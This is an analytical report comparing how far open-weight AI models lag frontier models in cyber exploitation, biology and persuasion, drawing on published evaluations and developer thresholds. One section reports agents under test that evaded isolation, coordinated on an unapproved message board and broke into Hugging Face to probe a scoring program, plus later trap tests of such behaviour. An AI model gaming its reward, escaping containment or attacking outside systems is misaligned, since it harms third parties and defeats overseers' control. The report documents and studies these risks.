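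Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues say the papers were bad enough that this is unlikely to explain the result.

AI reviewers also assessed the agents' work during the project. They never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continuing. The AI reviewers' verdicts would be inexpensive to collect as a training signal, but they would be open to reward hacking.

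Human reviewers are slow and inconsistent. The original authors needed days for the in-depth reviews, so grading 16 attempts at one question would take weeks. Ordinary conference review is quicker but less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. If one committee's decisions were correct, the other accepted about half of the good papers and about one in six of the rest, for a J of about 0.33.

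Models' judgment seems to be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would do next. In November 2025, a judge that knew how the session had ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, this had risen to 64%. But the judge was another Claude model, and Anthropic chose moments when the human had done badly.

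### How AI research could speed up the other domains

Skill at AI research adds risk beyond its direct dangers because it can be used to make practice tasks for other skills. Good tasks are scarce in several hazardous domains, including attacks on web applications. Preparing them is mostly engineering, and a program can check much of it by confirming that the application starts, that a known attack passes the task's check, and that an attempt to cheat fails it. A follower whose model could do this work could make thousands of tasks, repair their weak checks, and train its next model on them. Faster training code would also let it run more practice on the same chips.

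Engineering skill helps most directly where building the check is the hard part, as with software attacks. In biology and persuasion, a better engineer could build a better predictor from existing results, but new results would still have to come from laboratories and human participants.

*RSI-Forge* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that turned published papers into 210 runnable research tasks. The researchers tested models on 120 of these tasks, and in 68 a model beat the agents' reproduction of the original paper's method. The models could keep their notes and code between attempts, but their parameters stayed fixed.

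*RSI-Env* (2026) lets agents retrain their own model and change the software around it. Without seeing any test scores, one such system raised its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 65.2% to 73.2%. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, which is one more correct answer on a 30-question exam. The researchers also had trouble keeping earlier gains while adding new ones.

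### What followers report

The clearest claim from a follower comes from MiniMax, one of the Chinese companies that the US agencies accused of copying American models. In March 2026 it said its model M2.7 does about 30% to 50% of the work in certain research and development tasks, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026). MiniMax had an early version of the model build the software that lets the model work with the company's research groups. The Decoder reports that the resulting system searches the literature, tracks experiments, finds bugs and fixes code in the daily work of MiniMax's reinforcement learning team. According to the MiniMax model card, the model also built dozens of skills (reusable tools and instructions) for reinforcement learning experiments.

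MiniMax measured all of this itself, and a share of the workload doesn't show how much better the next model was or how much sooner it arrived. The work MiniMax describes is also mostly engineering, the part of AI research that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could already do.

Xiaomi is a more specific example of a follower using AI to improve its verifiers. It used an agent to find loopholes in its practice tasks, some of them security tasks, before training on them. However, people at Xiaomi chose the tasks and designed the crash check, and it is unclear how much the agent's work added to the final model's skill. The evidence supports the claim that followers use AI to build and repair training material, but it doesn't yet show a cycle that runs without people or speeds up with each model.

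### The domains compared

The table compares the checks by cost, delay and accuracy. The persuasion figures assume pay of £12 an hour and conversations of 9 to 14 minutes.

| Domain | Cost of one check | Delay | Accuracy and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software exploits | Almost nothing beyond running the program | Usually seconds | Close to exact for a crash or a takeover. Doesn't test whether an attacker stays hidden. |
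| AI engineering | Computing time, low for small models and high for full-sized ones | As long as the test run takes | Precise for speed or a test score, though small results may not hold at full size. Choosing worthwhile research still needs expert judges, who often disagree. |
| Persuasion | About £2 to £3 per conversation, with hundreds needed to compare two versions | Minutes for one conversation, weeks for tens of thousands, months for lasting effects | Very noisy, and opinion change is a weak guide to action. Simulated listeners are cheap but agree little with people. |
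| Chemistry | Almost nothing for calculations; materials, equipment and skilled staff for a real reaction | Seconds for calculations; the length of the experiment for a real reaction | Good for many calculated properties, which don't show whether a reaction will work. |
| Biology | $39 per sample for a simple protein test, far more for a full procedure | About a day to ten days for a simple test, weeks for a long procedure | Noisy even for simple tests. A correct procedure can fail in unskilled hands. |

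## How far followers lag behind in each domain

If easy checking helps followers most, open-weight models should trail the leaders least in software attacks and most in laboratory biology. Evaluators usually measure the lag as the number of months between the follower's release and the release of an older closed model that scored about the same.

Uneven progress distorts this count. Suppose the best closed model scores 40 in February and a new one scores 57 in April. A follower that scores 40 in June trails by four months. If the follower improves to 45 by August, it still falls short of the April model, so its lag has grown to about six months. Equal lags can also correspond to very different gaps in skill, because the leaders may have improved a little or a lot in the meantime.

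### Software attacks, matched to older models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. AISI used 70 short tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, and eight need more than ten years of security experience. The models had five attempts at each task, each using up to 2.5 million tokens.

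GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, open models trailed by 6 to 10 months.

The lag was longer on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates a human expert would complete in about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also seven months older and was not a leading model in security even when it was new.

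AISI combined the two sets of results and estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months. It treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. When a model stalls on a range, it is also unclear whether the model lacked security knowledge or lost track of a long plan. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

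The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put GLM-5.2 at the same four months with different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks by giving each model a skill level θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's skill from all the results, on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half of the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91% of the time. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, from February, in security and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall skill. It trailed by four months in security and six months overall, in line with the prediction.

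### Kimi K3 against the strongest models

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the strongest closed models of the time on The Last Ones and ExploitBench, which is built on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds the leading models' average ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's count of full takeovers.

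| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into a full takeover | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

A score gap this wide could reflect a lag of several months, because the leaders had just made a large jump. AISI describes the gains of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, as among the largest it has seen since it began testing. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. Kimi K3's 32% in the later report would put it behind both, about three months after they appeared. The comparison is rough, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the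 first report and 24% in the later one.

### Later measurements with GLM-5.3

Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security work. It announced the model in August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A study dated October 16, 2026, and listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the model 6 to 7 months behind closed models on Epoch AI's index of about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write exploits.

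Epoch's longer lag doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 is worse than GLM-5.2. Counting back 6 to 7 months from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If this count is right, no open-weight model on Epoch's index had matched Mythos Preview half a year after it appeared.

In a separate Epoch study, GLM-5.3 read security fixes for Firefox that developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim. ExploitBench also gives the model the fix.

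GLM-5.3 did less well on long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading closed ones.

An estimate based on task length gives a similar lag. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to measure how long a security task a model can complete, based on the time the task takes a human. The Decoder reports that open models trailed by about 5.7 months, and that the length of task models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models could therefore complete tasks about half as long as the leading models could.

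### Tests in which followers came close or led

Vals, an AI evaluation company, built two simulated company networks. In one, the model had to break in through a public website, and in the other, it had to break into one company to reach another. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency citing WIRED's November 2026 report, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers can use, completed 81%.

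In the harder network, DeepSeek reached 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model reached 27. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* says that the overall percentages are averages over the two networks. If both networks count equally, DeepSeek scored about 78% in the easier one and the OpenAI model about 75%. The follower would have led slightly in the easier network, but it trailed by 19 points in the harder one. These results cover only two networks, so they are suggestive at best.

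Two open models also did well in a test by the Israeli company A Security, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The company generated new web applications with 14 planted flaws each, so no model could have practiced on them, and ran each model three times. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3, the other open model, and Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run. The other four closed models found fewer.

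These percentages match 13 and 12 flaws out of 14, so the lead may be a single flaw. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and none came from Anthropic. All the models worked inside A Security's own system of four agents, and a good system can make up for some of a model's weaknesses.

### Zero Energy and the next gap

AISI tested three OpenAI models on a harder range called Zero Energy (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, December 1, 2026). Unlike most ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker. It simulates a company with separate Windows networks for office work, management and research, encrypted internal traffic, and software that protects each machine. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to recover a stored form of the administrator's password for the research network.

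Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost per run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and nobody was defending the network. A router error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. The perfect scores are therefore weaker evidence about real companies than they appear.

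AISI tested no open-weight model on the Zero Energy range, so its results there show how far the leading models have advanced but not how far open models lag behind them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to reach Astra's level during 2027, because AISI's results suggest that they trail by 4 to 6 months. His forecast assumes that followers will match this jump as quickly as they matched earlier, smaller ones. On Epoch's figures, they had not matched the Mythos Preview jump after six months.

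### Why the security results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which models the followers were compared with. AISI and Epoch AI matched followers to older models, so they report the lag in months. UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the strongest models available, and Vals did much the same with DeepSeek.

Followers also generally score closer to the leaders on easier tests. Vals gave credit for each objective completed on the way through a network, so a model could score 73% without finishing an attack. ExploitBench's top level requires a complete takeover, and both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored zero there. The two Chinese models did best where A Security had planted flaws that are easier to exploit than browser memory flaws.

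Each test also sets its own token limit. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. A follower's score may therefore reflect the token limit as well as its skill.

Followers are cheaper to run, and comparisons at a fixed token limit don't account for this. A full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, a user could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times and keep any run that worked. Extra runs help only if a model sometimes succeeds, as Kimi K3 did when it finished the range once in ten runs.

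### Rival explanations for Kimi K3's weakness

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so The Decoder suggests that a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of general knowledge and programming but little exploit work. This would explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests and badly on exploits. The Decoder infers this from the pattern of scores and doesn't report an experiment that tested it.

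GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation well. The US agencies accuse its developer of copying American models too, yet CAISI found it closer to the leaders in security than overall. An older Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, also had much the same weakness as Kimi K3. When CAISI tested it in late 2025, it scored 83.8% on the GPQA science questions, against 86.9% for GPT-5 and 78.8% for Claude Opus 4, but 40.0% on the Cybench security test, against 73.5% and 46.9%. It also trailed both on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, where refusals to help with attacks should matter little.

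Lawfare cites an independent evaluation that found Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, competitive on structured security tasks but worse than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at finding and exploiting flaws. This may be because Moonshot's models are weaker at long tasks with many actions, whatever the topic.

Specific training improves exploit writing, as Xiaomi's gains after reinforcement learning suggest. Moonshot may lag because it did less of this training than Z.AI or Xiaomi. This is compatible with The Decoder's explanation, because a company that couldn't copy exploits could still have practiced writing them.

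*Deliberate restraint.* Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Moonshot reduced the attack skills of a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Tencent did the same with Hy4. Both releases followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Kimi K3 came out months before that proposal. In the joint tests, it attempted every kind of attack without being stopped by its safeguards, and it beat the best earlier open model. Moonshot may still have deliberately left exploit tasks out of K3's training, but nothing in the results suggests that it did.

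Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited UK AISI and CAISI to a selective set of tests, and their estimate of its overall security skill rests on ExploitBench alone. This makes the estimate uncertain but can't easily explain how far Kimi K3 fell behind the leaders. It achieved a full takeover on none of the 41 flaws, while the leaders succeeded on almost half. If it had a 7% chance on each flaw, it would fail on all 41 only about 5% of the time. On The Last Ones, all models had the same budget of 100 million tokens. A larger budget might help Kimi K3 more than the leaders, since it had more of the range left to complete.

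Further tests could separate these explanations. A researcher with Kimi K3's weights could test the effect of the token limit by giving the model ten times the budget. The researcher could also compare its skill at exploiting flaws with its skill at repairing them, which Anthropic's filters presumably block less often. A large difference would favor blocked outputs as the explanation. If a short course of practice without a teacher closed much of the gap, the model had mainly lacked practice, whatever the reason.

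### General capability and software engineering

Outside security, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. That equals 8 points on its general index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points. On an Epoch test unrelated to hazards, which measures whether models understand photographs of furniture assembly, followers trailed by about seven months.

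Epoch's figures contradict the prediction that easy checking shortens the lag, since they show a lag of 6 to 7 months in security and 4 months overall. CAISI's figures support the prediction, with a lag of 4 months in security and 6 months overall. The two sources measured different followers at different times. The leaders' April jump was also especially large in security, which lengthens any security lag measured afterward more than the overall lag. Neither pair of figures is strong evidence for the prediction.

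CAISI ran most of the same models on each test in its report on GLM-5.2, so the results can be compared across types of task. Scores are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
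| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science questions) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The followers trail most on the first four tests, where a program can check success. On PortBench, hidden test cases check whether the new program works, yet GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as Mythos Preview. A verifier that is easy to run evidently doesn't let a follower catch up when the task is long and the leaders can practice with the same kind of verifier.

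The followers also did relatively better on SWE-bench Verified than on PortBench. SWE-bench Verified is public, so developers can practice on similar tasks, while CAISI keeps PortBench private. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but on CAISI's private test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Developers probably underestimate the lag when they calculate it from public tests.

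### Biology, chemistry and persuasion

None of these assessments gives a lag for biology or chemistry. AISI warns against applying its security results to other skills. The closest evidence is the two sets of science questions in CAISI's table, but both mix physics, chemistry and biology.

On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about as well as Opus 4.8. Each model's margin of error is about 2 points, so the test can't distinguish GLM-5.2 from Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview. Scores above 90% also leave little room for the leaders to pull ahead. On FrontierScience, GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 8.5 points, roughly twice the standard error of the difference. It trailed Opus 4.8 by 5 points, which could be due to chance.

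Both tests use questions with known answers, which are the part of science that is easy to check and therefore easy to practice. Neither test involves working out why a real experiment failed or writing a protocol that someone could follow, so these results don't show that followers have caught up in hazardous biology. The prediction that followers trail most where success needs a laboratory remains untested.

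CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and the model answered more often and in more detail than the US models. CAISI scored only compliance and level of detail, not whether the answers were right. A follower can therefore be more willing to help than its rivals while knowing less.

AISI could measure how far open-weight models lag in biology by running its protocol-writing and laboratory tests on them. Comparing how well beginners do with leading and follower models would be much harder. With 153 people, the trial by Hong and colleagues could not clearly separate the results of beginners using leading models from those using the internet alone, and the difference between a leading model and a follower is presumably even smaller.

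There is no comparable estimate of the lag in months for persuasion either. The closest result is that Hackenburg and colleagues' small Llama model matched an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but leading models have improved since.

### Has any follower passed its teacher?

The White House asserted in a memorandum of April 23, 2026 that models built by unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true. His example is the security skill of GLM-5.1, Z.AI's model before GLM-5.2.

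None of the measurements here shows a follower passing its teacher in a hazardous domain. GLM-5.2 only tied Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, four months later, and Z.AI may have learned from other models. Kimi K3, whose teacher Kratsios named as Fable, is far behind the leading models in the one domain where evaluators compared them closely. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat GPT-5.6 Sol in A Security's test, but nothing identifies GPT-5.6 Sol as its teacher. The small model that Normann and colleagues trained to gain administrator access had a known teacher and performed worse than it.

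A convincing comparison would test the follower against a known teacher, in the version that the follower copied. Both models would need the same tools, the same token budget and no safeguards. The tasks would have to be new to both models and hard enough that the teacher often fails. To show that reinforcement learning made the difference, the developer would also test the follower after distillation but before reinforcement learning.

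The comparison would need many tasks as well. Suppose the teacher exploits 20 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws and the follower exploits 25. The follower leads by 12 percentage points, but if the results are independent, the standard error is about 11 points. With 400 tasks of similar difficulty, the standard error would fall to about 3.5 points, and a 12-point lead would be clear.

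## Whether the checkable domains are the most dangerous

A follower model can help someone cause serious harm even if it is less capable than its teacher.

Suppose skill is scored from 0 to 100, serious harm becomes possible at 60, and a copy usually scores about 10 points below its teacher.

| Teacher's skill | Copy's skill | What the follower still needs to reach 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | Nothing. It is past 60 while still trailing by 10 points. |
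| 65 | 55 | Some practice against a verifier |
| 50 | 40 | A lot of practice on its own, or a stronger teacher |

To reach 60, the follower has to overtake its teacher only if the teacher is below 60. Even then, it could learn from a stronger teacher later, unless it has to be the first to reach 60.

How much a follower can copy depends on the skill in the answers it can collect. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable is open to everyone and blocks high-risk requests, while Claude Mythos goes to organizations that Anthropic has vetted. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), older models answer the requests that Fable blocks, Opus 4.8 for security and Opus 5 for biology. A rival who collected Fable's answers about exploits would therefore mostly be copying Opus 4.8.

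### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish their own definitions of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical in security if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model.

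GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the public flaws had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a private version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On flaws from those months, Astra managed to run code of its choice in 31.5% of attempts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The public score probably overstated its skill, although the newer flaws may be harder and the two figures may count success differently. OpenAI relied more on expert-led tests, in which Astra took over a computer through a hardened browser and combined several new flaws in a hardened operating system to gain root access.

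| Threshold | Models the developer places there | Models it places below |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical in security | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | GPT-5.6 Cyber, rated High |
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | GPT-Rosalind-6 (October 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | |
| Anthropic, CB-1: help with known chemical or biological weapons | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 | |
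| Anthropic, CB-2: help with novel ones | None | Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) |

GPT-6.2 Sol is a lighter model that costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra. On the recent browser flaws, Sol succeeded in 50.5% of attempts and Astra in 53.5%, so the Critical rating reached a cheaper model within about eleven weeks. However, Infobae also reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. How serious the Critical rating is therefore depends on what counts as well protected.

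Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team needs to design and deploy a new weapon. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes results from a test in which expert teams had 16 hours to complete a difficult research task with Mythos 5.2's help. In a task about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

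The blog's author agrees with Anthropic that the model is below CB-2, but asks what score would have put it above. MCNAIR, which reviewed the same decision for Mythos 5.1, points out that the decision depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automatic test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knows of dates from May 2026. Developers therefore lack a check that takes little human work for whether a model has crossed the line in biology, just as followers lack one for training.

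### Software attacks: a teacher past the line

By OpenAI's own rating, at least one possible teacher has been above the Critical threshold since September 2026, so followers don't need to overtake the leading models to reach it. If they stay four to seven months behind, as AISI estimates they are, they would reach it between January and April 2027.

A follower may not be able to learn the most advanced security skills by copying alone, because OpenAI offers them only to approved users. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A follower would therefore probably have to practice exploits on its own.

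General programming skill may take a follower model part of the way to finding and exploiting software flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, reports Anthropic's account that it did not train Mythos Preview to find flaws, and that the ability came from better reasoning about code and more autonomy. Kimi K3 is a counterexample because it is strong on general tests but weak on exploits.

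Many attacks also need much less than Critical skill. Mosk looked at known flaws in Chinese companies' products, mostly routers and cameras. For the flaws that attackers later exploited, the first evidence of an attack appeared a median of 175 days after the flaw became public. Attackers can break into devices that haven't been updated using only published flaws, and GLM-5.3 could already turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits.

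### Biology: copying for known weapons, experiments for new ones

Anthropic already treats its models as having crossed the threshold for known weapons. A follower could in principle cross it too by copying written help, so the shortage of quick automatic checks in biology doesn't prevent this. Slow laboratory work is still a barrier to using the help, but it doesn't stop a follower from learning to give it.

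Anthropic uses the classification to decide which protections a model needs, and it doesn't show that a beginner could make a weapon with a model's help. In the trial with 153 beginners, models from mid-2025 had no clear effect on who completed the core laboratory sequence. Copying is also harder because Fable blocks most biology research. Those requests fall back to Opus 5, which is itself at CB-1, so stopping a copier there depends on Opus 5's own protections.

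Refusals can hide what a model knows. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organizations, has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). On a test of hazardous biology knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and answered 78.3% correctly, while Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. A follower that copied Astra's answers would miss some of what Astra knows.

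No teacher model has reached CB-2, so a follower can't learn to develop novel weapons by copying one. A follower would need a laboratory, or a predictor trained on laboratory results, to reach that level first.

The gap between today's teachers and CB-2 may be small. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged the model to be below CB-2. The latest outside test, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, found mixed changes from earlier models and gives no sign of a sudden jump (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). But if a later teacher crosses CB-2, followers could copy it, and the lack of a verifier would matter much less.

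### The case that software attacks are the greater risk

An attack on software can cost little, reach thousands of victims from one location and spread by copying. An attacker can also test whether an exploit works before using it, with the same check that rewards a model during training. Someone preparing a biological attack has no such quick test.

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly meant to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

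The scoring program was the verifier, so the incident resembles reward hacking that spread to another company's computers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were the likely cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as one reason for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks.

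OpenAI later set traps modeled on the incident, using the hardest ExploitGym tasks. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Training can apparently reduce this behavior a great deal. But OpenAI also monitors its models' reasoning and can stop a task, while anyone who downloads an open-weight follower can run it without monitoring.

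The main counterargument is that people can usually repair the damage from a cyberattack. A company can fix the flaw, rebuild its systems and restore its data, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face leads to lost money and trust, not deaths. This argument is weaker for hospitals, water systems and power grids, where a long, widespread outage could kill people. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion program to support the security staff who protect such infrastructure, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

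### The case that biology is the greater risk

The argument that biology is the most dangerous domain rests on its worst possible outcome. A pathogen that spreads between people keeps causing harm after the attacker has stopped, and nobody can recall it. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Even an attack with a very small chance of causing a similar pandemic could have a higher expected harm than many ordinary computer break-ins.

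Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm of each success. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts on companies a year, half succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is $5 billion a year. If there are also 10 biological attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 10 million people, the expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year. If AI help raised that chance to 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be 10,000 deaths a year.

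Computer break-ins are frequent enough to count, but nobody can measure whether the chance of a deadly pandemic is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. Which of the two domains is more dangerous depends heavily on that probability, and on how someone weighs deaths against billions of dollars.

Skeptics can point out that past attempts at biological attacks mostly failed. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. It caused no known infections, partly because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. Its members had either not recognized this basic problem or not been able to fix it. Good advice might have helped them, and an AI model could give such advice to a similar group.

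Possible misuse of AI in biology is harder to identify than a break-in. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports Anthropic's September 2026 statement that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. These cases are therefore weak evidence of weapons work, whereas nobody doubts that the agents broke into Hugging Face.

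The dangerous capabilities that are easiest to check automatically tend to cause harm that is frequent but repairable. Follower models will therefore probably make computer break-ins more common sooner, but how easily a domain can be checked is a poor guide to whether it could produce the worst single event.

### What early access did for defenders

Defenders can use the same verifiers as attackers. A crash that proves an exploit works also shows the software's maintainers that there is a bug to fix. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, a strong model, for defensive work. Mosk measured how much the model helped 13 of them, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco.

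He counted the flaws that companies disclosed in their products each month from October 2025 to September 2026. He compared the change at the 13 firms with the change at 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. Disclosures at the 13 firms rose by about 120%, or about 36 per firm per month, relative to the Chinese firms. Disclosures of serious flaws rose by about 150%. When he repeated the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect.

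Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, the increase was only about 40%, and the statistical evidence was weaker. That comparison ends in May 2026 because some of those firms may have gained access in June. The increase relative to Chinese firms was also smaller at first, at about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second, so much of the difference between 40% and 120% may come from the shorter period. Some may also come from other differences between the Chinese firms and the much larger Glasswing firms.

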